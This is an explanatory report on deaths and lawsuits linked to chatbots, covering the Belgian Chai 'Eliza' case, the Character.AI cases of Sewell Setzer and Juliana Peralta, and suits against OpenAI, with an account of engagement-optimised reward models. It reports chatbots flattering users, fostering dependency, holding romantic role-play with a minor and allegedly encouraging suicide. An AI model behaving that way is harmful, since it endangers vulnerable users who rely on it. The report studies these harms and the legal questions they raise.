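# Deaths and lawsuits linked to chatbots, and the deployment features that recur in them

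## How a chatbot product is built, and how these cases are known

Since 2023, families in several countries have linked the deaths of relatives to long exchanges with chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Most were suicides, some were killings, and a few were accidents. In the United States, many of the families have sued. The main defendants are Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters; OpenAI, which makes the general assistant ChatGPT; and Google, which makes the Gemini assistant and licensed Character.AI's technology in 2024. As of early December 2026, no chatbot death case has reached a verdict.

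A chatbot's replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company builds a product around the model, and its choices form the deployment context: the persona, the memory, the interface, the rules on who may use it, the monitoring, and the conditions in which people use it. If a chatbot contributed to a death, the cause might lie in the model, the deployment, or both. The remedies differ because a company can rewrite a persona or add an age check without changing the model, while a harmful tendency in the model carries over to every product that uses it.

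### One message, step by step

Suppose someone opens a companion app (a product sold for friendship, romance or role-play), picks a character and types that she has had a bad day. Before the model responds, the app assembles a much longer text and puts her message at the end.

The system prompt goes at the top and contains hidden instructions for how the model should behave. It usually includes a persona with a name, a tone, a role and perhaps a life story. The company does not always write the persona. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida described how this worked on Character.AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an early ruling in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. By Garcia's account, users made their own characters by entering a name, a description and a "definition", and could share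 them with strangers or keep them private. They could also write a persona for themselves. Garcia alleged that user-made characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data.

Many products have a memory feature that saves notes from earlier conversations, such as a sister's name or a recent breakup, and adds them to the text the model receives in later ones. The model's internal settings are the same for every user and do not change during a chat, so the user's impression of being known comes from these saved notes.

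The conversation so far follows the system prompt, and the app resends it with every new message, up to the limit of the context window (the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply). In a short chat, the system prompt may be a large share of that text. After several hundred messages, nearly all of it is the conversation, and the product may have cut or summarised the oldest parts. A long session therefore gives the same model very different text to work from.

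The model then writes its reply one fragment at a time, picking each based on how probable it is given the preceding text. Developers shape those probabilities in training, first with a huge body of text and later with signals about which replies are better, often human ratings. The later stage can introduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the evidence or the user's interest, because people often give high ratings to replies that agree with them.

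Separate programs called classifiers may check the user's message, the draft reply or both, scoring the text for risks such as signs of self-harm. The company decides what score counts as high and what happens then: nothing, a notice with a crisis line, a refusal, the end of the conversation, or escalation to a human reviewer, a parent, a crisis service or the police. A product can therefore detect a risk without responding to it. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, died in April 2025. His parents allege that OpenAI could stop dangerous conversations and flag them for human review, and used that ability against requests for copyrighted material but not in conversations about self-harm, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

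The last part is the screen, which shows the user a reply under a name and perhaps a face. Small details here can make a chatbot seem human. Garcia alleged that Character.AI displayed moving dots, as if somebody were typing, and that its characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh". The dots are part of the interface and the words are text from the model, so the impression of humanity can come from both.

Character.AI also later changed both its model and the conditions of use. In ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, a company spokesperson mentioned a separate version of its language model for users under 18 and a notice to adolescents who have spent more than an hour on the platform.

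### Would the problem follow the model?

A working test is to imagine the same trained model in a different product. If the problem would disappear, the deployment caused it; otherwise, it is a model-level failure.

A chatbot character might profess love and ask the user to stay faithful. With a different system prompt and no saved history of the romance, the same model would answer questions about overdrafts on a bank's help page. The romance comes from how the model is deployed, although a model that reliably refused romantic role-play with children would also have limited it.

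A model whose training rewarded agreement may flatter users across different products, praising a weak business plan in one and endorsing a false belief in another. A careful system prompt can reduce this tendency, but removing the prompt brings it back.

A default personality is harder to assign to either the model or the product. ChatGPT has a recognisable manner even when nobody has written a character for it. Much of that manner comes from training and would follow the model into another product, so the test points to the model. But the company also chooses and sells that manner, much as a companion app chooses a persona. In *Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), Raine's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately launched GPT-4o, the model their son used, with human-like mannerisms and heightened sycophancy to foster dependency. If they are right, the fault is in the model, but launching it that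 way was a product decision. It seems better to label such features "mixed" than to force them into one category.

The test is only a thought experiment, because nobody can rerun a death with one part of the product changed. Some faults may also depend on both the model and the rest of the product, such as a weakness in the model that shows only after hundreds of messages. Controlled experiments can vary one part at a time, but only with simulated users or volunteers at low risk.

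Garcia's lawsuit provides a rough legal counterpart. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* lists the allegations on which Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component part. One was that building the language model into the app made the app defective and caused Setzer's death. Under that theory, the harm came from the combination of model and product, but no court later tested it.

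The user's own circumstances are a separate factor, including age, illness, bereavement, loneliness, medication and whether anyone notices that something is wrong. Companies don't create these circumstances, but they can make them matter less or more, for example by keeping children off the product. OpenAI relies heavily on them in its defence in the Raine case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court Raine had disclosed risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, from the several years before he first used ChatGPT.

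Such a history does not settle whether a chatbot contributed to the harm. In California a plaintiff has to show that the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, though not necessarily the only one, a standard Ayanian cites in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. In most of these cases, the argument over causation is about whether the product made things worse for a person who may already have been at serious risk.

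### The legal terms

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened and which laws they think the defendant broke. Everything in it is an allegation. The defendant can reply with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the case fails even if every allegation is true, or with an answer, which admits or denies the allegations and raises defences. If the case goes on, each side must hand over relevant documents and data in a stage called discovery.

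Conway's order in *Garcia* decided motions to dismiss, so she took Garcia's allegations as true for that purpose. The order's detailed narrative of Setzer's last year is therefore a summary of Garcia's account rather than a set of findings.

Wrongful death is a claim by relatives or the estate that somebody's fault caused a death. Product liability is the responsibility of makers and sellers for unsafe products. Its two main forms are strict liability, where the plaintiff must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, and negligence, where the plaintiff must also show a lack of reasonable care. A product has a design defect if its design makes it unreasonably dangerous, even when it works as intended. Failure to warn means that the maker did not tell people about a danger. The court let Garcia's failure-to-warn claim proceed because she alleged that she would have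 kept her son off the app had she known the risks. Raine's parents plead both design defect and failure to warn under strict liability, and again under negligence.

All of this assumes that a chatbot is a product. Character.AI argued that it sold a service, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI likewise calls ChatGPT "a software-based service". Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age confirmation, but not for her claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

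Her distinction is close to the one between deployment and model, but not the same. Sycophancy is hard to place in it, because it is a property of the design that appears only in words. Trained tendencies also pose a problem for design-defect cases, which often depend on whether a safer design was feasible. A lawyer can point to an age check that a company could have installed, but it is much harder to specify an alternative version of a trained tendency. The National Law Review article illustrates this difficulty with a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that nobody specifically programs the individual things a generative model does.

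A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually with no finding about who was right. Dismissal "with prejudice" means the plaintiff cannot bring the same claim again.

### Where the cases stand

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, an app company's survey of court dockets, records that Garcia's case against Character.AI, the first of the American death suits, ended in a settlement, as did three other families' suits against the company. The plaintiffs dismissed all four with prejudice in October 2026. The terms of Garcia's settlement are not on the docket. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, which Harrison Dupré (2026) also reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

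Most of the litigation now concerns OpenAI. Judge Stephen Murphy's order of 3 February in San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), joined twelve suits from several California counties into one coordinated proceeding. Not all of them involve a death. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces a tally from the plaintiffs' motion. Of the eight cases the motion discussed, five were wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48.

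In April a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over two deaths, as Daily Journal reported in *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling was procedural and did not address fault. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general and four private plaintiffs filed new suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The organisation behind the private suits expects them to join the San Francisco proceeding. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December, the families in that proceeding were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

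### What each kind of evidence can show

A court's findings after a trial would carry the most weight, because both sides would have challenged the evidence under oath. None exist yet.

Company admissions come next, since a defendant has little reason to concede a fault it does not have. They tend to be general. In words quoted by ABA Journal, OpenAI acknowledged moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", without conceding anything about any particular person. A company's statements in its own favour, such as OpenAI's assertion that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, are claims by a party and need the same checking as the family's claims.

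Full chat logs are the best record of what the person and the model wrote, in what order and over how many hours. They may lack the system prompt, the stored memories and the classifier scores, and they don't cover the rest of the person's life. Access is also uneven. The estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, alleges that OpenAI is withholding his full chat history, according to TechBriefly's *Estate sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother* (2025). In the Raine case, by contrast, OpenAI bases its defence on a reading of the whole history.

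Accurate excerpts chosen by lawyers can show that an exchange took place, but not how typical it was or what came before it. The Volokh Conspiracy post fairly calls the plaintiffs' motion "a partisan presentation", and the description applies equally to a defendant's selections.

A feature's recurrence in several complaints is weak evidence that it recurred in people's lives, unless the logs or other facts specific to each case support it. The Raine complaint lists five features of GPT-4o that allegedly fostered dependency: persistent memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and round-the-clock availability. The motion to coordinate the other ChatGPT cases, filed less than three months later, contains the same list almost word for word, and the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group, worked on both. Bernard and Hendrix also found long identical passages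 in the attorneys general's suits. Conway's ruling gives lawyers a further reason to present events as the result of design features.

Family accounts are the weakest evidence of what happened inside the chat, because many relatives learned of it only after the death. Garcia, for example, discovered her son's attachment to a character only after he died. But relatives are the best available witnesses to sleep, school, friendships, and who knew what. One account can contain both kinds of statement. When Garcia (2025) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee about chatbot memory that captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids", she was describing the inside of a product, which a parent cannot observe directly.

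### Eight questions for every case

The same questions apply to each death, whichever company made the chatbot. Some answers exist only in company records that no outsider has seen, so they are given as "unknown" rather than "no".

| Question | What the answer mainly concerns | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the persona: the company, another user or the person chatting? | Deployment; mixed if it is a trained default | System prompt or character definition |
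| What did the product remember from earlier conversations? | Deployment | Stored memory entries |
| How long and how often did they talk? | Deployment and user circumstances | Time-stamped logs |
| Who else knew about the conversations or the distress? | User circumstances | Family, friends, clinicians |
| What did the product do to prolong use? | Deployment; the model, where its replies invite more chat | Logs, notifications, company documents |
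| Could a minor get in? | Deployment | Sign-up process, age checks, app-store rating |
| What did monitoring detect, and what followed? | Deployment | Classifier scores, records of human review |
| What did the model say? | The model, under the influence of its setting | Full chat logs |

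## Chai and the death of a Belgian user in 2023

One of the earliest cases comes from Belgium. Nearly all the public evidence goes back to La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023), an interview with the widow of a man in his thirties who had killed himself a few weeks earlier. The newspaper changed the couple's names to Claire and Pierre to protect their two young children.

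Pierre was a health researcher who had started a doctorate. About two years before his death, he became anxious about climate change. He put his thesis aside, read everything he could find on the subject, withdrew from his family and turned to religion. Claire said he came to believe that only technology and artificial intelligence could solve the problem. Long before he found the chatbot, she had once urged him to go to an emergency department, but the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him.

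Six weeks before his death, Pierre began talking to a character called Eliza on the Chai app. He told Claire it was a chatbot, and at first she paid little attention, although he was soon typing to it morning and evening. She learned what was in the conversations only after he died, when the family found them saved on his computer and phone.

La Libre's journalist also read the conversations. Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. The early exchanges were about overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Later the chatbot wrote that his wife and children were dead, and that he loved it more than he loved Claire. Pierre suggested sacrificing himself if Eliza would look after the planet.

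Claire is convinced that he would be alive without Eliza, and La Libre reported that a psychiatrist he saw from time to time felt the same. These are opinions about what would otherwise have happened, and chat logs cannot prove them right or wrong. The description of the chat is better supported than in many cases, because someone outside the family read the text.

### Gaps in the record

La Libre printed only a small part of the six weeks of conversation. VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, had known of the case for weeks but did not report it. VRT journalist Tim Verheyden explains why in *Is it true that only a chatbot encouraged a man to commit suicide?* (2023). VRT had asked the family's intermediary whether Pierre had earlier psychological problems, might have had a psychosis, or took medication that can affect behaviour. The intermediary dismissed the questions as intrusive, and the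 interview with Claire fell through. Verheyden thinks the printed excerpt shows at most that the chatbot did not stop Pierre. Pierre also mentions an earlier suicidal episode in the excerpt, which apparently happened after he had started talking to Eliza. La Libre does not say when it happened or whether anyone knew about it.

It is unclear who wrote the Eliza persona that Pierre used. Eliza was the app's default character, but Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) found that searching for the name also brought up several user-made versions with different personalities. None of the reports identifies which version he used.

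What Eliza could remember is also uncertain. The app let a character's creator enter facts for it to remember, and a chatbot can use whatever part of the current conversation it still receives. But nobody has described Chai saving notes about Pierre from one conversation to the next. Mieke De Ketelaere, the AI expert who had put the family in touch with La Libre, was interviewed in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal* (Lovens, 2023). She called Eliza's claim to remember earlier conversations a lie because a chatbot does not remember, which is a little too simple given what the app and chatbots can do.

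De Ketelaere also suspected that people were using the chatbot to amuse themselves at Pierre's expense, partly because it gave casual replies such as "Work sucks". The evidence for this is thin. She had found that the platform's rules barred developers from typing replies live, and a model trained on fiction can produce such phrases on its own.

Nobody has published message counts or hours of use. Pierre was an adult, so age checks are not relevant to his case. De Ketelaere told Lovens that the exchange continued after the word "suicide" came up. Chai kept logs of all conversations, but there is no public information on whether any system flagged Pierre's conversations or whether staff read them while he was alive.

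### The app and its model

William Beauchamp founded Chai Research in Cambridge, England, in 2021 and moved it to California the next year. Its app offered characters such as "your goth friend" and "possessive girlfriend", and the company did not market it as a mental health product. Beauchamp told Vice that the app had 5 million users.

As on Character.AI, Chai users could create their own characters. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, June 2023), a company paper, describes a creator choosing keywords such as "bubbly", then a name and a picture, and publishing the character for others to use. Before publication, Chai fed thousands of logged conversations to the new character and ran a safety classifier over its replies. Chai discarded the character if the classifier flagged too many replies as unsafe. The paper came out after Pierre's death and does not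 give a start date for this screening, so the screening may not have covered the Eliza he talked to.

All the characters ran on versions of GPT-J, a free model from the research group EleutherAI. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), roughly a thirtieth as many as the OpenAI model that Chai later used for comparison. Chai trained it further on novels, because it had found that ordinary dialogue made the model bland, and frequently retrained it on recent user conversations. Some early coverage, including La Libre's main article, confused GPT-J with ChatGPT. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* has the wrong name in its headline and the right one in its text.

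### How Chai trained for engagement

Chai described its method in a paper published the same month as La Libre's article. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, assume that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will talk longer and come back more often. They built a reward model, a program that scores replies, on that assumption and used it to decide which replies people saw.

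Chai needed examples of good and bad replies to train the reward model. Paying people to judge replies would have been slow and expensive, so Chai based its labels on what users did. It gathered 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply, and recorded what happened next. Under the main scheme, a reply got a 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and a 0 otherwise. With K set at 1, only the last reply in a conversation got a 0. Setting K at 2 worked better, and higher values brought no further gain. Another scheme gave a 0 to any reply the user asked the app to regenerate, and a third used star ratings.

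Chai then trained GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, to predict the label from the reply and the text just before it. For a candidate reply r with label y, the score is an estimated probability:

R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, the conversation so far)

When a user sent a message, GPT-J generated four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app displayed the one with the highest score. For example, if the candidates scored 0.41, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.73, the user saw only the last one. This selection did not change GPT-J, since it happened after the replies were generated.

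The main labelling scheme cannot distinguish enjoyment from distress, because a reply gets a 1 whether the user keeps typing out of amusement or desperation. A reply that persuades the user to close the app and ring a friend gets a 0.

Chai tested the system by comparing users who had the reward model with users who did not. It measured conversation length as the average number of messages a user sent per session, and the largest gain it reported was 70%. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of whether people continued lengthened conversations by 50.9%, while one trained on the same number of regeneration requests lengthened them by 20.6%. Every tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Choosing from 16 candidate replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%, but Chai stayed with four because of the cost and the delay, since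 one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

A separate test followed new users for 30 days, with three versions of the reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that produced the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three. Longer sessions and users returning the next month are evidently different goals, and a company can train for either. The paper reports all changes relative to users without a reward model and does not give the share who stayed. The retention figures have a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way. Parts of the paper also seem unfinished, with an "X" in place of some numbers.

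No source ties this training to Pierre's death. Irvine and colleagues do not mention him, and nobody has established which version of the system he used or whether a reward model picked Eliza's replies. Thomas Rialan, another co-founder, came closest to an admission when he told Vice that it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model because Chai itself had done the "optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging", but he was speaking about the product in general.

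Chai kept using the method after 2023. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combined three small models, picking one at random to write each reply. The paper found that this system held users' attention better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. Each small model still used a reward model to select among candidate replies, and the company still judged success by engagement and retention. Chai has since replaced GPT-J with its own models, which it also trains on user feedback.

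Other companies have used similar signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned its social characters in 2024 and 2025 partly on whether the user wrote again within ten minutes. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports that training a model to attract "love" reactions raised them by up to 28% and also made its tone more "positive and bubbly". The reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

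### The crisis text

Beauchamp told Vice that Chai had responded to the news of the death by adding helpful text, which would appear under the chat whenever someone discussed something that might be unsafe, as on Twitter and Instagram. He sent a picture in which a user asked a character about suicide and was referred to a hotline.

Vice's journalists tried the app and found that it still supplied very harmful content about suicide when they explicitly asked for it. The Flemish newspaper De Standaard tested the same technology and concluded that it could encourage suicide, according to a forum post on its report, *Chatbot convinces Belgian to commit suicide*. Vice's test does not reproduce Pierre's case, because the journalists asked directly, while his conversations drifted over six weeks. It does show a weakness in the remedy, since adding a notice under a reply does not remove harmful content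 from it.

Chai's research from that spring suggests why self-harm was easy to miss. In *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) tested whether moderation drove users away. They gave new users different versions of the model and counted how many came back after 30 days. Training on replies that users had suggested raised retention by 27.6% over the original model. Removing the unsafe suggestions before training cut that gain to 20.6%. The largest gain, 34.5%, came from training on all the suggestions and then filtering unsafe messages in the live app.

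The paper therefore gave Chai a commercial reason to moderate, up to a point. But the paper lists hate, sexual content and violence as categories for screening the training data, not self-harm.

The June safety paper included self-harm, but it measured safety by the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe words. That method would catch crude language but would probably miss a chatbot agreeing, in gentle terms, with a man's plan to sacrifice himself.

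Problems continued well after the notice. In March 2026, Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that Chai did not refer users to anyone who could help, even when it detected signs of self-harm in their messages.

### How much was the model?

Later simulations suggest that GPT-J's age and size do not fully explain the episode, although it was a weak model by later standards. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, turned 18 reported cases, including Pierre's, into templates for thousands of invented conversations. They ran these on four newer models without system prompts, and another model graded whether each reply made the situation better or worse.

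In the suicide scenarios, 91.9% of replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 improved the situation. Euryale, a popular role-play model adapted by independent developers, made the situation worse in 58.7% of its replies. That figure was 61.4% in the psychosis scenarios, where the researchers placed Pierre's case. Euryale has 70 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-J.

The researchers did not test the model that Euryale's developers started from, so the comparison cannot show that role-play training caused the poor results. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages and a smaller model from the same family did the grading, which may have helped GPT-5's score. The researchers also chose to file Pierre's case under psychosis, though no published report gives a diagnosis.

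Under the working test, Eliza's name and any personality written for it in Pierre's case belong to the deployment. So does the reward model, if Chai was using it on his conversations, because the company could have switched it off without changing GPT-J. The training on novels and user chats changed the model itself, and its effects would have remained if the model had been used in another product.

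Eliza's constant agreement is the hardest part to explain. Language models tend to continue a text in the direction it is already going, so a weak one might have echoed Pierre's despair even if Chai did nothing to encourage it. A devoted persona or a program that favoured replies likely to keep him typing could have had the same effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require the character's definition, the full log and, if a reward model was running, the replies it rejected. Chai has said it stores users' conversations on a private server. No lawsuit has forced it to produce Pierre's, although Belgian authorities opened an investigation into the company in July 2024 after a lawyer complained.

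## Character.AI and the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Juliana Peralta

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI, a larger rival of Chai, after working at Google on LaMDA, a conversational model. Google declined to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left in November 2021 and launched the Character.AI app in September 2022.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide three months later. Both had spent months talking to Character.AI chatbots that played characters from popular fiction, and their families learned what the conversations contained only after the deaths.

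### How a character is made

In The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), a company spokesperson said that users made almost all the characters on the app. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), the lawsuit that Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, filed that October, describes the form for creating a character. The first field is the name, which can shape the replies by itself if it appeared in the model's training data, as with "Albert Einstein". The next fields are a one-line tagline and a description of up to 500 characters. The greeting opens every conversation and is the only line that a person writes for the character. The longest field, the definition, can hold any text, but creators mostly use it for sample dialogue.

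The sample dialogue probably does the most to keep a character consistent, because the model receives it along with the conversation and tends to continue in the same style. Users can edit a character's replies and rate them from one to four stars. The ratings mainly affect that character.

Creators can see how many people have talked to their character but cannot read the conversations, so only the company can notice if a character responds badly to a suicidal child.

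Who controls a character also matters in law. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and Character.AI might have claimed that protection if its characters had counted as user content. Garcia's lawyers therefore argued that the company's model produced everything except the greeting, often against the creator's wishes. To test this, they opened an account as a 13-year-old in June 2024 and built a character based on Beth Dutton from the television series *Yellowstone*. They specified that Beth would never fall in love with or kiss anyone, but the character kissed the user after a few exchanges. Another character, which was supposed to hate telling stories, told one as soon as the user asked.

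The tests lasted about two hours and the lawyers chose which results to report, so the tests cannot show how often characters ignored their instructions. But they suggest that some of the romance on the app came from the trained model. If so, rewriting a character's definition would not reliably have removed it.

### Sewell Setzer

Setzer started using Character.AI two weeks after his 14th birthday and continued for ten and a half months. According to Garcia, he became withdrawn within a month or two and left the school basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up in the morning, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. He used his snack money to pay for the $9.99 monthly subscription. School and bank records could confirm these details, but they could not show that the app caused his decline.

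He talked to several characters, including a teacher and a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy). Most came from *Game of Thrones*, and he wrote to them as invented princes. He became most attached to Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the series. Their conversations were romantic and sexual, although Garcia alleges that he had mentioned his age in his chats. In one exchange, the character asked him to stay faithful. He wrote in his journal that he was grateful for "not being lonely". In another entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without the character and that they both became depressed when apart.

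Garcia alleges that after Setzer mentioned suicide, the character kept returning to the subject. According to her complaint, in one exchange it asked whether he had a plan and, when he voiced a doubt, replied that this was no reason not to go ahead. But in another exchange that Garcia's lawyers also quoted, Setzer promised not to hurt himself, apparently because the character had asked him not to.

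Some of the saved replies carry the label "edited". Garcia's lawyers could not recover the originals and suggested that they might have been worse. Setzer may instead have changed a milder reply to suit the story. The company's records should show which happened.

Setzer's parents noticed something was wrong and found a therapist, who met him five times in late 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and recommended less time on social media. On 23 February 2024, after he got into trouble at school, his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. He tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. Five days later he found the phone, and he exchanged a few messages with the Daenerys character shortly before he died.

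### Juliana Peralta

Peralta's parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, sued in September 2025. Their lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), who had also represented Garcia, filed two other suits against Character.AI the same day. Washington Post reporters viewed 300 pages of Peralta's conversations, so the account of what the chatbot wrote does not depend only on her family's lawyers.

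Peralta was an honour-roll student who loved art. Her parents told CBS News that she had mild anxiety but had been doing well, and that she became increasingly distant in her last few months. She downloaded Character.AI in August 2023 and used it for less than three months. She felt left out by her friends and confided in Hero, a chatbot based on a character from the video game *Omori*.

Hero behaved like a loyal friend, promising never to leave Peralta out and telling her that she did not deserve to be ignored. When she wrote that there was no hope and that she was going to write a suicide note, Hero asked her to stop and said they had to work through it together, "you and I". It suggested that she tell people in her life how she felt and advised her to keep a therapist appointment her mother had made, but she died about a week before it.

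Her parents allege that other characters introduced sexual themes into their chats with her, that Hero repeatedly encouraged her to return to the app, and that she came to feel unable to confide in family, friends, teachers or counsellors. The logs can show how often Hero invited her back, but not whether she would have told someone without Hero. She had posted a few times about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and Montoya found the posts much later.

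Christine Yu Moutier, the chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, told The Washington Post that the software seemed to put empathy and the specialness of the relationship above "the person staying alive". That fits Hero's replies, which were kind but stayed optimistic as Peralta's messages became darker.

### The two cases compared

The answers for Setzer come mostly from his mother's allegations, and those for Peralta from her chats and her parents' suit.

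| Question | Setzer | Peralta |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the persona? | Probably another user; he also wrote personas for himself | Probably another user; she called herself "Kin" |
| What did the product remember? | Unknown; Garcia alleges that the character "seemed to remember him" | Unknown |
| How long and how often did they talk? | Ten and a half months; total hours unknown | Under three months; almost daily talk of self-harm (alleged) |
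| Who else knew? | His parents and therapist knew of his distress but not of the chats | Her mother knew of some distress but not of the chats |
| What prolonged use? | Emails about new features; a character that asked for loyalty | Replies that encouraged her to return (alleged) |
| Could a minor get in? | Yes; Apple's App Store rated the app 12+ | Yes; same rating, so Apple required no parental approval |
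| What did monitoring do? | Offered no help and did not alert his parents (alleged) | Offered no crisis resources and alerted nobody (alleged) |
| What did the model say? | Professed love; returned to the subject of suicide (alleged) | Comforted her and advised her to seek help |

The two teenagers would have needed different protection. A rule against romantic role-play with children would have prohibited the conversations central to Setzer's attachment, but it would have allowed Hero's reported replies to Peralta. She needed the app to recognise that she was in danger and bring in someone outside the chat.

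### Why a character may treat suicide as part of the story

On Character.AI, much of the text the model continues is fiction. In Setzer's chats, a prince was talking to a queen from a series full of violent deaths. If the prince speaks of dying, a plausible next line is something the queen would say, such as a plea, a vow or a question about his plans. A crisis line number would be out of place in the story. An instruction to stay in role makes in-character replies even more likely. Unless the company adds a warning to the text, there may be little in it to indicate that the words describe a real child's intentions.

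Setzer's last messages would be hard for any monitoring system to flag. He wrote about coming home to the character without mentioning death, and the character encouraged him. Those lines are ordinary in a fantasy romance, so a classifier that scored them alone would probably have missed the danger. A system that took account of what he had written earlier about suicide would have had a better chance. Peralta's messages were much easier to interpret.

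Both teenagers had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks. According to the police report on Peralta's death, the phrase appeared to refer to the belief that people can move their consciousness into a reality they prefer. People discuss this belief in online forums, so it probably did not come from the app, but Peralta talked about it with Hero. A user who holds it may take a story about another world more literally, while the model replies as if the story were only fiction.

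Character.AI had no crisis notice when either teenager died. A classifier could have triggered one or stopped the role-play, regardless of what the character's definition contained.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for wrongful death and product liability. She also alleged that the defendants had broken a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online with children under 16, engaged in deceptive trade practices, profited unjustly from her son's subscription and personal data, and intentionally inflicted emotional distress. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product.

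In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the case proceed. She dismissed the emotional distress claim, partly because any outrageous conduct was directed at Setzer when Garcia was not present. Garcia had asked to drop Alphabet from the case.

Character.AI's free-speech defence relied on its users' right to receive speech, which the First Amendment protects along with the right to speak. Conway agreed that the company could assert this right on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once allowed a beer seller to defend the rights of young male customers. But the company also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech. It compared its characters with those in video games and with people's interactions on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection.

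Conway found the comparison incomplete because the company had not explained how the chatbot's output resembled these things. Courts protect video games because they communicate ideas. She cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who questioned whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions about content to a language model. Conway thought the chatbot's output was closer to that situation but left the company free to raise the argument again.

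Garcia's lawyers stressed the company's control over what the characters wrote, to keep the characters from counting as user content. This created a weakness in her position, because the more control the company had, the easier it could be to argue that the words were its own speech.

On product liability, Conway started from the rule that ideas and words are generally not products. Courts had rejected product claims over a violent video game and *Dungeons & Dragons*. But a Florida court had allowed a claim that Lyft's ride-hailing app had distracted a driver and caused a crash, because the alleged defect was in the app rather than in any idea it expressed.

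The same distinction explains why Conway let Garcia's product claims proceed over the app's design but not its content, which included the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. The alleged design defects were the missing age check, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of a way to report problems or a setting to exclude indecent content. The content still mattered as part of the chain of events, because Conway reasoned that the alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

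Most of these design defects belong to the deployment, and a lawyer could prove them without quoting the chatbot's replies. A missing age check, for example, is a defect whatever the character says. The human mannerisms are harder to classify as a deployment defect because they come partly from the model. In Peralta's case, Hero's reassurances would count as content and the lack of any alert as design.

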